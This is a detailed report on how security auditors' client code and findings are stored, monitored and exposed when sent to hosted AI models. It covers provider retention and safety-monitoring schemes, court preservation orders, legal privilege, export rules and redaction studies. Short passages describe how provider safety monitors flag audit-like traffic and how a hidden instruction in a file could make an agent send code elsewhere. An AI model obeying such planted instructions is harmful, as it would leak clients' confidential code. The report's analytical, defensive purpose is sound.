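5. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer collects it from storage or through an API and can feed it into its existing security software.
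6. The customer's staff compare the alert with the stored conversations and decide what happened. Anthropic's employees do not review the content.

In September Anthropic described the main protections (customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review) as individually opt-in. An auditor could therefore truthfully tell a client that it "uses EFS" while leaving one of them off, so the client should ask about all three.

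OpenAI's version resembles EFS until it detects a possible problem. In a ZDR deployment, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and can send OpenAI the relevant content if it wants to appeal.

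OpenAI's August preview also described a second arrangement, in which OpenAI stores the content but only the customer controls the encryption keys. The nearest match in the November terms is Private Retention with PSP, whose encrypted logs OpenAI's staff may read only if the law requires it. The terms don't specify who holds the keys. If only the customer could decrypt the logs, OpenAI would need the customer's help to review them when the law required it. The legal exception may mainly concern images that OpenAI is obliged to report, but an auditor should ask OpenAI who can decrypt the rest of the logs.

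| | Default rule for Covered Models | EFS, all options on | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | With Anthropic or the cloud host, 30 days or more | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | With OpenAI |
| Encryption keys | Provider's, unless the customer adds its own | Customer's | Customer's | Customer's in the August preview; unspecified in November |
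| Who or what reads it | Automated systems; approved reviewers if flagged | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems; people if the law requires |
| First to investigate an alert | Anthropic | Customer | Customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |

Private Retention may store less than a complete record. For its Responses and Decisions endpoints, OpenAI refers to keeping flagged content and a sample of requests. This does little to protect an auditor, whose flagged requests are likely to include the exploits. Private Retention also covers fewer endpoints than ZDR. For example, it leaves out the embeddings endpoint, so if OpenAI moved the firm from ZDR to Private Retention during an audit, the firm would need to ask what happened to its embeddings traffic.

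### Whether the provider's software can read the text

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objected to both designs because a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't mean the company's systems can't. Software has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you".

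The objection is correct, but it also applies to ordinary ZDR, under which the provider's software already reads each request. Under EFS and PSP, that software reads requests a second time, many of them together. Both also require the customer to have a store of text that ordinary ZDR would not create. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the protections can be equivalent to ZDR. The claim is fair with regard to the provider's own archive, but it doesn't account for the customer's new one.

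How much protection this gives depends on whom the customer is worried about. Customer-held keys make it harder for a curious employee at the provider to read the prompts, and a thief who breaks into the provider's ordinary storage won't find a month of prompts there. A more capable intruder could take over the monitoring software, which has permission to read every customer's store. The provider could also change what the software looks for. A customer's access log would show that the software had opened a file, but probably not what it did with the contents.

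Independent inspection of the software would answer part of the objection, as would a secure enclave that proved which software was running. As of September, neither company had published an outside audit of its design. OpenAI has since published its white paper, but this is the company's own description of its system, not an independent check.

Customer-controlled storage moves the running example's 12 million tokens of code from the provider to whoever holds the account. If that is the audited organisation, it gains a second copy of its own code, but an outside firm gains an archive of its client's code, draft exploits and findings, perhaps beside the archives of other clients. The firm would be wise to give each client separate storage and agree on a deletion date.

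Storage should cost little. Raw traffic of 5.2 million tokens a day comes to 156 million in 30 days, or about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes a token. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and the cloud host bills the customer for storage and transfers. The larger burden is staff time. Help Net Security observed that the customer is now responsible for the queue of alerts, and Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI's design, saying that zero retention only moves the work of investigation. A bank already has a team for this, but a three-person audit firm would have to check its own alerts between other tasks.

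### Audit traffic that looks like an attack

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what PSP should catch. A user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or about which security tools could detect an intruder. The Next Web quotes her as saying that, seen together, these requests might show "that somebody is actually attempting a cyber attack". They could equally come from a penetration tester working under contract, because an auditor also looks for a weakness, tests whether an outsider could reach it and then checks whether the client's defences would detect the intrusion. Since it is the sequence that looks suspicious, monitoring across requests may flag an audit more readily than screening each request separately.

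Tests of a model's safeguards have the same problem. An auditor may ask the auditing model to write 300 variations of a harmful prompt, send them to the target model, and then ask the auditing model to grade the replies. The auditing model's provider sees the whole set twice, and may not know that the target model's owner has agreed to the test.

*Claude Security is now in public beta* describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is open to organisations whose legitimate security work may resemble misuse and trigger the safeguards that block risky requests. An auditor admitted to the programme should still ask how Anthropic stores requests flagged by its other systems.

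Under the default rule, flagged text can outgrow the ordinary log. Forrester relayed Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards diverted requests to an older model in under 5 per cent of sessions. That is an average over all customers, and diverting a request is not the same as flagging it for retention, but 5 per cent will serve as an illustration. Suppose an audit runs continuously, sends 400,000 tokens of code a day and has 5 per cent of it flagged. If Anthropic keeps flagged text for the full two years, it will eventually hold

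0.05 × 400,000 × 730 = 14.6 million tokens,

compared with at most 12 million in the 30-day log. The two stores are about equal when Anthropic's systems flag 4 per cent. An audit that stopped after 90 days would leave 1.8 million flagged tokens behind once the ordinary log had emptied, with a high proportion of the exploit code among them.

With EFS and automated review, Anthropic doesn't hold this archive, because the flags go to the customer. PSP avoids one at OpenAI, but problems arise if OpenAI restricts the auditor's account. An alert's category and severity don't show whether the activity was an authorised test or a crime. To win an appeal, the auditor may therefore have to send OpenAI the conversation that PSP had kept from its staff, including details of the client's unfixed fault. The audit contract should state who can approve that disclosure. Otherwise the auditor will have to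 choose between breaching confidentiality and losing access partway through the work.

Even the label reveals a little about the audit. If OpenAI knows which client a project serves, a run of severe cyber alerts suggests that the audit is finding something serious, but doesn't show where the problem is.

### Whether outside auditors qualify for interim ZDR

Anthropic offers the interim arrangement to eligible customers for "their own internal business applications". Using Fable to examine a company's own code fits this wording, though Anthropic must also accept the company as eligible. Anthropic or the cloud host contacts eligible customers, and others can ask to be considered. The makers of certain products built on Claude can also extend ZDR to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The maker of a code-scanning product could seek such an agreement.

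It is unclear whether a consultancy that audits other companies' code is using Claude for an internal or an external application. The consultancy could argue that its auditing tool is internal, because only its own staff use it and the client receives only a report. But the material belongs to the client and the consultancy is selling a service, which is a reason to call the application external. Anthropic's published terms don't define "internal" or mention auditors. "Internal" seems the more natural reading for a firm that never gives clients access to the model, but a firm that relied on that reading without asking Anthropic would be making a promise to its client on Anthropic's behalf.

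Anthropic seems to expect professional firms to use EFS for client work. KPMG helped design it, and one endorsement that Anthropic published with the announcement lists "our clients' work" among the sensitive areas where a firm could now apply AI. Anthropic also said it was working to support third-party offerings that serve eligible customers. None of this settles the wording of the interim arrangement, which is separate from EFS and meant to end once customers have moved to EFS.

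Written confirmation from Anthropic would settle the question for one firm, but not permanently. Anthropic can change or withdraw interim ZDR, including in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to ZDR traffic. A false alarm could therefore lead Anthropic to change or withdraw ZDR during an audit. The confirmation should explicitly cover client code, and the audit contract should require the firm to stop sending material if the terms change.

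A client that qualifies for ZDR or EFS can avoid most of the doubt by opening the account itself and giving the auditor access to a dedicated workspace. The application is then much easier to describe as the client's own, any stored text stays in the client's cloud, and Anthropic's notices go to the client, whose code is at stake. But the client can also see the auditor's prompts and alerts, which would compromise an audit meant to test the client's staff without warning them.

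## The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting logs

Providers' deletion promises usually have an exception for legal requirements, and a 2025 court order showed how much that exception can cover. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers later joined. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of them, and they wanted OpenAI's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting the logs. For the next four and a half months OpenAI had to keep prompts from customers who had nothing to do with the case, including many prompts it had promised to delete within 30 days.

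### What OpenAI had to keep

In January 2025 Wang refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" of the logs and instead asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. Despite the phrase "output log", the duty also covered prompts, which is where an audit's source code would be. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) describes the duty as covering the model's inputs and outputs.

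The next day OpenAI (2025) wrote to Wang that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to businesses, governments and others. Wang declined to reconsider, but told a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would make the data public. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered chats that users deleted for other reasons.

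The table shows who was affected, according to OpenAI's chief operating officer in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025).

| Service | OpenAI's usual practice | Covered by the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | Yes |
| API on standard terms | Removes logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API endpoints under zero data retention (ZDR) | Stores nothing | No |
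| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | No |

OpenAI stored Enterprise chats, which were exempt from the order only because Wang clarified on 27 May, two weeks after issuing it, that she had not meant to include them. ZDR customers needed no exemption, because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts to preserve. A small audit firm on the Team plan, which OpenAI also sold to businesses, had neither protection.

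Lightcap's exemption was for ZDR endpoints, and the evaluations endpoint is not one of them. A firm that deleted a saved test set in June 2025 therefore could not safely assume that OpenAI had erased it.

In the running example, OpenAI's 30-day log would have held prompts going back to mid-April on 13 May, and the order would have stopped OpenAI deleting any prompts for the next 136 days. By the end, OpenAI would have held 166 days of prompts, or 66 million tokens instead of the usual 12 million. With random rereading, those prompts would cover more than 96 per cent of the codebase, compared with 45 per cent under ordinary deletion.

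### How the duty ended

OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end the general duty to preserve logs, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Later that month Lightcap described the remainder as user data from April to September 2025, which a small legal and security team could open only to meet legal obligations. The agreement set no date for deleting it. OpenAI may therefore still hold the code of a client whose American auditor used the standard API that summer, long after the audit contract required its deletion.

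OpenAI also agreed to continue keeping all new logs from accounts associated with nearly 90 internet domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains belonged to news websites. A similar list could cover a company's accounts if the company is in a legal dispute with a provider, or if someone in such a dispute is interested in it.

### The 20 million chats

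A preserved log stays with the provider unless a court also orders the provider to hand it to the other side. The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI appealed, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that she had given too little weight to the privacy of users who were not parties to the case.

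Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the limited sample size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting access to the logs protected those interests adequately. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones have been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. An auditor who sends a client's code to a provider also does so voluntarily, but the client may not have agreed to it.

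The sample contained only consumer chats, so it posed no risk to auditors who used the API and a small risk to those who used personal ChatGPT accounts. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept tens of billions of logs. If the total was 40 billion, a random sample of 20 million would include one chat in 2,000, and an auditor with 100 chats from the period would have had about a 5 per cent chance that at least one was included. Removing names and email addresses would do little to protect an auditor's chat, because a distinctive function can identify a company's product without them.

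OpenAI first tried removing more. According to the publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), its software made over 19 billion redactions in about 15 million logs, an average of more than a thousand per log. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI had to supply a version with fewer redactions. A provider that redacts enough to hide a client's code may therefore have to supply a less redacted version.

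In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers renewed their request for penalties in July. They allege that OpenAI had destroyed "virtually all" of its API logs and kept deleting ChatGPT conversations after the May 2025 order, so it had to replace about a million conversations chosen for the sample. If this is true, much of the audit material that OpenAI was supposed to keep no longer exists, which would suit the clients but harm the publishers. Clients cannot check for themselves whether OpenAI kept or deleted their data.

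OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats. It has also used them in its defence. In a brief of 23 October, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies of text in the whole sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In early November, the publishers and OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the main copyright questions without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

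Other providers have received such demands too. According to OpenAI's account of the lawsuit, Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in a separate case.

### Stored data and future traffic

The 2025 order gives auditors a strong reason to prefer ZDR to a short retention period. A court can order a provider to keep data it promised to delete in 30 days, or even in seven, and the provider breaks no contract by complying if its terms allow for legal requirements. Under ZDR, the provider never stores the prompts, so a court cannot recover them from it.

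This protection is stronger for past prompts than for future ones, because a court might order a provider to start storing them. *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 case against the file-sharing site TorrentSpy, is an American precedent. The site kept no logs of its visitors' requests, but the requests passed through its servers' working memory. A magistrate judge in California held that data in memory counted as stored information and ordered the site to start saving it, and a district judge upheld her order. ZDR prompts also pass through a provider's memory and, at OpenAI, leave data in the prompt cache.

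An order to log every ZDR customer still seems unlikely. The California judge limited her ruling to the facts of that case, in which TorrentSpy's visitors were directly relevant to the infringement claim. American courts have to weigh a demand for evidence against the burden it imposes, and recording thousands of uninvolved businesses would be hard to justify. An order aimed at one named account is easier to imagine, given the list of domains in the October agreement.

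Such an order would apply only from the day it took effect, so an auditor who was warned quickly could limit how much code was logged. Suppose the auditor in the running example has ZDR and stops sending code three days after a court orders OpenAI to log the account. OpenAI would hold at most 1.2 million tokens, or 6 per cent of the codebase. Under ordinary 30-day retention, it would already have held 12 million tokens on the day the order took effect. The notice terms that an audit needs for changes to ZDR should therefore also cover court orders, where the law allows it, although no contract can oblige the provider to defy the court.

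The newer designs from Anthropic and OpenAI store prompts in the customer's own cloud account, so a litigant who wants the logs can direct the legal demand to the customer instead of the model provider. A small audit firm may have fewer lawyers than OpenAI to resist that demand.

### Trade secrets

Besides the risk of litigation, a company that sends audit material to a provider can weaken its own rights in the material by disclosing it carelessly. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is not generally known and its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it.

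Using a hosted model does not by itself give up the secret. Companies routinely send secret designs to suppliers under contracts that restrict how the designs are used. A business agreement that requires confidentiality, bans training and limits staff access is good evidence of reasonable measures. A personal account that allows training is much weaker evidence, particularly if the client knew its auditor was using one. A client that had forbidden such accounts could argue that its own measures were reasonable and that the auditor broke them.

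Contract terms can impose a duty of confidentiality on the auditor and, through the auditor, on the provider, but they cannot restore secrecy after a leak. The client may win damages from whoever caused the leak, but competitors who had no part in it can generally use the ideas in the published code.

### Legal privilege

Companies often have a lawyer commission a sensitive security review to try to keep the findings out of later lawsuits. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Sending the review material to a hosted model can put both protections in question.

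In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a financial executive charged with fraud had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same New York court, ruled that neither protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had not used it at a lawyer's direction. Rakoff also relied on Anthropic's privacy policy. The law firm O'Melveny explains that Anthropic had told users in the policy that it could train on their conversations and might disclose data to third parties, so Heppner had "no reasonable expectation of confidentiality".

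Other judges have protected AI-assisted work. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. He treated the program as a tool, not a person, and noted that work product loses its protection when it is disclosed to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California judge held that prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers were work product. The three decisions, none of which concerned a security audit, conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner was a represented client working on his own, while Warner and the lawyers in *Tremblay* were preparing their own cases.

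Business terms that rule out training and restrict disclosure would address much of Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality. An engagement letter can also put a lawyer in charge of the audit and the choice of model, and Rakoff left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use. But these arrangements cannot turn an ordinary review into legal work. In 2020, a Virginia court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside investigator's report on its data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway, even though a law firm had supervised the work. A routine AI-assisted code audit would probably fail the same test, whichever model the auditor used.

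### Export controls and data protection

The law also restricts where a provider may process some material or who may see it. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled source code to a server abroad is an export, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Most commercial code needs no licence for most destinations. Audits of encryption products, military suppliers or a model's knowledge of weapons are more likely to involve controlled material.

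The regulations exempt data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, as long as no third party gets the means to decrypt it. This helps a company that stores encrypted files overseas, but not one that uses a hosted model, because the model needs the plain text. The regulations also cover some technology for developing intrusion software, but exempt sharing a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it. The provider of an auditing model usually isn't one of those people, so an auditor should get advice before sending a working exploit to servers abroad.

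A contract can specify where material is processed and stored, and limit which staff have access to it. If the material needs a licence, the provider's consent does not replace it. The auditor also remains liable even if another party promises to pay its fines.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when audit material contains personal data, as chat logs and samples of training data often do. It requires a written contract with any company that processes such data on another's behalf, and it restricts transfers outside Europe. Companies often meet the transfer rules with standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The EU's Court of Justice upheld those clauses in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment but noted that they do not bind foreign authorities. The sender therefore has to check whether the recipient can honour the clauses under local law, and stop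 the transfer if it cannot.

Wang ordered OpenAI to keep data even where privacy laws required deletion. The order covered European users' data until the parties reached their agreement in October. Until then, an auditor could not have enforced deletion, even with signed standard clauses and OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise. Removing personal data from the logs before sending them would have avoided the problem, at least where the audit did not need that data.

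## Security firms that review client code with hosted models

Security firms read their clients' code, so they need a rule about when a consultant may send it to a hosted model. Several firms have published their rules, and clients have begun to ask about them when a job starts. IOActive's *The Evolution of AI-Powered Security Consultants* (2026) quotes one client's head of security, who would treat anything that left the engagement's perimeter as a breach of the non-disclosure agreement.

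### What firms tell their clients

The Australian consultancy Volkis lets its consultants put client data into a company Claude subscription unless the client objects, according to its *AI Usage Guidelines* (updated July 2026). Volkis has turned off training on that account and set a 90-day retention period. In the running example, the prompts stored over 90 days would cover most of the codebase. The firm's administrators can read the prompts while they are stored, so people who never worked on a client's audit may be able to see its code. Consultants must remove personal data before entering client data, and they may not use routers or proxies that could alter the data or share it with another company.

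A client can opt out while agreeing on the scope with Volkis, which then gives the consultant more time. The audit may therefore take longer or cost more.

Even if a client has not opted out, consultants need its permission to develop exploits specific to its systems when the information could put it at material risk. They also need permission before giving a model vulnerability data, access tokens or passwords. This rule is hard to apply to a code audit, because when a model finds a fault in ordinary code, it has produced vulnerability data, and the next prompt in the session will contain it. It is therefore better to ask for permission before the first session.

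Trail of Bits, a New York security firm with about 140 staff, has a handbook specifying which tools employees may use. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, writes in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that they may use Claude Code or Continue.dev on client code but not Cursor, another AI coding tool. The ban on Cursor doesn't apply to blockchain projects, probably because much blockchain code is public. For sensitive clients, the firm cuts off the AI agent's web access. This makes it harder for a malicious instruction hidden in a file to make the agent send the code elsewhere, but the model's provider still receives every prompt.

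Guido also gives clients a reason to think carefully before refusing AI. AI was the first to find about 20 per cent of the bugs Trail of Bits reports, and on suitable projects the firm's auditors went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. The firm would like to run models locally for confidentiality, but in March 2026 Guido considered open models not yet good enough. Trail of Bits' *Privacy Policy* covers website visitors and applicants, so clients have to check their contracts for the terms covering their code.

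The German firm SRLabs used hosted models only to review code that was already public, according to its *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025). Open-source projects made up about 80 per cent of its code reviews, and it was setting up an internal server for the rest. SRLabs chose providers that promise not to store or inspect prompts, but did not treat the promise as a guarantee.

IOActive also favours local models, though it concedes that the client's developers have almost certainly already sent much of the same code to hosted assistants. It is more worried about exposing the audit's findings. Banning the auditor from using hosted models may therefore protect the list of faults in the client's code more than the code itself.

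### The chain from client to cloud host

When an auditor uses a commercial scanning service, the material can pass through four other companies:

client → auditor → tool vendor → model provider → cloud host

The security firm, its tool vendor and the model provider may each keep a copy of the client's code under their own terms. Some audits involve fewer parties. For example, a consultant who uses Claude directly has no separate tool vendor.

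Semgrep sells a code scanner that can send customers' code to hosted models. According to Semgrep's *Data privacy and legal considerations*, the amount of code sent depends on the feature. To assess a finding from an ordinary scan, the model receives the flagged code and minimal surrounding context. An AI-powered detection scan, which looks for new faults, sends the model full files and any background documents the customer has uploaded. The default providers are OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, both under zero data retention (ZDR).

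Semgrep itself stores much more. Suppose an outside auditor runs a detection scan on a client's repository:

| Company | What it receives | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The repository | Local copies, session transcripts and draft findings |
| Semgrep | Repository files and uploaded documents | Prompts, responses and code for up to 6 months; finding details indefinitely |
| OpenAI, or AWS through Bedrock | Full files while the model runs | Nothing under ZDR, with listed exceptions |
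| AWS as Semgrep's storage host | Uploaded documents, scan reports and facts derived from the code | Stored copies until Semgrep deletes them |

AWS can both handle Semgrep's model requests through Bedrock and store its documents and reports in S3. The ZDR agreement covers the requests but not the stored files. If Semgrep logged every prompt in the running example for 180 days, its logs would contain about 97 per cent of the codebase (1 − 0.98<sup>180</sup>), while the model provider would hold almost none of it.

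Customers can ask Semgrep for a minimal-retention option that keeps prompts and code out of its logging tools. It makes the most difference for features that send short excerpts. For detection scans, Semgrep still stores uploaded documents, scan reports (which can include code snippets) and facts about the codebase, such as file names and symbols.

In an earlier version of the terms, Semgrep said that it logged prompts and responses, including code snippets, to evaluate performance, but also that it deleted shared snippets once the results came back. These statements are difficult to reconcile. Semgrep also expected to send more context in future, perhaps whole files, so a client that approved the service when it sent only relevant lines should check which features its auditor now uses.

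The auditor's editor settings can also change which companies handle client code. *AI Privacy*, Zed's guide to its code editor, lists who handles each kind of request. If the auditor uses a model through Zed's own service, Zed's agreements with providers require zero data retention (ZDR), except for models such as Anthropic's Covered Models. If the auditor enters a personal API key, the provider's terms for that account apply instead. A gateway adds another company with its own terms, while running the model on the laptop removes the outside provider. Zed also warns that its edit-prediction feature can send the surrounding text to the chosen provider with each keystroke. An auditor could therefore disclose code just by typing a note in a client's file.

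### What a subprocessor list and a client's consent cover

A subprocessor is a company that processes a client's data for the client's supplier. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation to use a subprocessor. If the authorisation is general, the supplier has to tell the client about new subprocessors so that the client can object. These rules don't cover source code without personal data, so the client needs equivalent terms in its contract.

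A list of subprocessors shows the client which companies may receive its data, but often not which files each one gets or how long it keeps them. The list doesn't cover the supplier's own copies. Semgrep's list names OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, for example, but a client has to read the retention terms to learn that Semgrep may keep code for six months. The client also has to combine several lists, because Semgrep's doesn't cover the other tools on the auditor's laptop.

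Some customers can connect Semgrep to their own accounts with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google Gemini or xAI's Grok. An auditor who does this should check that the account itself has zero data retention (ZDR).

A client's consent is useful to it only if it covers every company that will receive the code. Permission for "AI-assisted review" doesn't specify which provider will read the code, whether the provider may see passwords in it, or what happens if the tool vendor adds another provider. The client also cannot waive the rights of others. Its repository may contain customers' personal data or code licensed from a supplier under a separate confidentiality agreement, and the client may need that supplier's permission before an auditor sends the code anywhere.

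An auditor could list on one page of the contract each company that receives material, what it receives and the date by which it must delete it. The page should also require new consent before anyone changes these details.

### Sending only the relevant code

The simplest way to reduce disclosure is to send less code. A conventional scanner can run locally, flag suspicious functions, and pass only those to the hosted model. The model may then miss a fault if the evidence for it is in code the scanner did not flag.

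Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, describe such a fault in libgit2, a library that lets programs work with Git repositories. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```c
/* smart_pkt.c: reads one packet */
if (packet_is_empty) {
    *head = NULL;      /* there is no packet to return */
    return 0;          /* 0 means success */
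}

/* smart_protocol.c: uses the packet */
error = git_pkt_parse_line(&pkt, ...);
if (error < 0) goto done;
if (pkt->type == GIT_PKT_ERR) ...
```

1. A model that sees only `smart_pkt.c` finds a function that returns no packet when the input is empty. This is safe if the calling code checks for it.
2. A model that sees only `smart_protocol.c` finds code that checks for an error before using the packet. This is safe if success always means that a packet exists.
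3. A model that sees both files can follow an empty packet from one to the other. The first function reports success, the error check passes, and the program tries to read a packet that isn't there. An attacker who can send an empty packet can crash the program.

A cautious model given only the second file might flag it, but it couldn't confirm the fault. *VULPO* (2025) reports a similar case from the Linux kernel, in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, repeatedly judged a function safe when given only that function. The model identified the fault once it was also given the function being called, which could return a null pointer when memory ran out.

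Larger tests have produced less clear results. Lira and colleagues took 509 known vulnerabilities and gave four inexpensive models either the vulnerable function alone, the function with the code it calls, or the function with the code that calls it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recognised more than 95 per cent of the vulnerabilities overall in every version. GPT-4.1 Mini did worse with more code. On the 237 functions it was given both with and without the called code, its recognition rate was 74 per cent without that code and 54 per cent with it.

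These results do not show that auditors can safely leave out surrounding code. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100 per cent. The vulnerabilities were also public, so the models may have seen them in training, an advantage they would not have with a client's private code. In a real audit, someone also has to work out which function to send.

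A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions, and found that 30.3 per cent of correct verdicts rested on faulty reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to the wrong line and described the faulty line as good practice. The rate varies with the model and the test. One reviewer for Lira and colleagues graded 251 of Haiku's explanations and gave 235 of them full marks, even though Haiku had received only the function itself.

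The GPT results suggest that adding more code can distract some models, and *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that adding context naively did not solve the problem. A better approach is to choose the context, as IOActive does. It uses ordinary software to map which functions call one another, then gives a model the relevant connections. In one firmware audit, a model given this information found that an update could be loaded without a signature check. The logic was spread over several functions, none of which looked wrong on its own.

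Sending a function along with the functions it calls roughly doubles the amount sent. In Lira and colleagues' test, prompts for C code averaged 2,367 tokens with the function alone and 4,785 with the called functions included. If a local scanner in the running example flagged 60 such functions a day, a provider with 30-day retention would hold about 4.3 million tokens without the called functions and 8.6 million with them. Both are below the 12 million it would hold if the agent chose its own files.

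An auditor can sometimes describe the relevant behavior of a file in one sentence instead of sending the file. For libgit2, the auditor could send `smart_protocol.c` with a note that the packet reader returns success but no packet when the input is empty. The model would then have enough information to find the fault, although someone would have to know that this detail mattered.

### Removing secrets and personal data

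A redaction tool replaces the sensitive text it finds in each prompt with labels such as `API_KEY_1` before the prompt leaves the laptop. It keeps the originals in a local table and restores them in the model's answer. The model can still report that a programmer left a key in the code, because the label shows where the key was.

In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,300 artificial prompts in which they had marked 4,014 sensitive items. They also tried having a small local model rephrase the prompts, and having it answer the easier requests itself so that those never left the machine. The table shows how much of the marked material still leaked, in whole or in part.

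| Type of prompt | Redaction alone | Redaction, rephrasing and local answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text with personal data | 15.3% | 0.6% |
| Configuration files with secrets | 31.8% | 6.4% |
| Proprietary code | 58.5% | 31.3% |

The test was strict, because a match of only four characters counted as a partial leak. For code, 12.3 per cent of the marked items still leaked in full with all three methods. The test measured only marked items, such as internal function names and database layouts. A tool could remove all of them and still send the provider the whole algorithm.

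Redaction is a poor last defence for passwords and keys, because an attacker needs only one that works. Even with all three methods, about 26 of the 730 marked items in the configuration files (3.6 per cent) leaked in full. The detector based on fixed text patterns caught AWS access keys but missed passwords, which have no standard form. It is safer for the client to replace live credentials with dummy ones before the auditor receives the repository, and to cancel any live ones it later finds in the prompts.

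### Renaming functions and variables

Renaming identifiers hides the names of a company's products and internal systems. An auditor could replace `verifyCustomerPassword` with `function_17`, remove the comments and keep a table for translating the findings back. The code would work as before, but the model would lose clues about what the programmer intended.

In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much obfuscation affects models' ability to find faults. Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. They applied 19 techniques to 565 vulnerable files in four programming languages and tested 15 models. A model succeeded only if it named the right type of fault. The table shows results for three of the models before and after the researchers replaced meaningful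 names in the code with meaningless ones.

| Language (files) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity, for blockchain contracts (128) | 83% → 77% | 68% → 66% | 89% → 84% |
| C++ (84) | 29% → 17% | 26% → 19% | 26% → 31% |
| Python (210) | 24% → 28% | 27% → 20% | 14% → 20% |

Renaming reduced detection in six of the nine comparisons and increased it in three. Li and colleagues suggest that misleading names sometimes distract a model from the code's behaviour. Most differences are small in absolute terms, and the largest, DeepSeek-V3's drop in C++, represents about ten files. Removing comments from the Python files changed these three models' detection rates by five points or less.

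The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would find. A firm can run the same comparison by planting known faults in a sample of code and auditing it with and without the original names.

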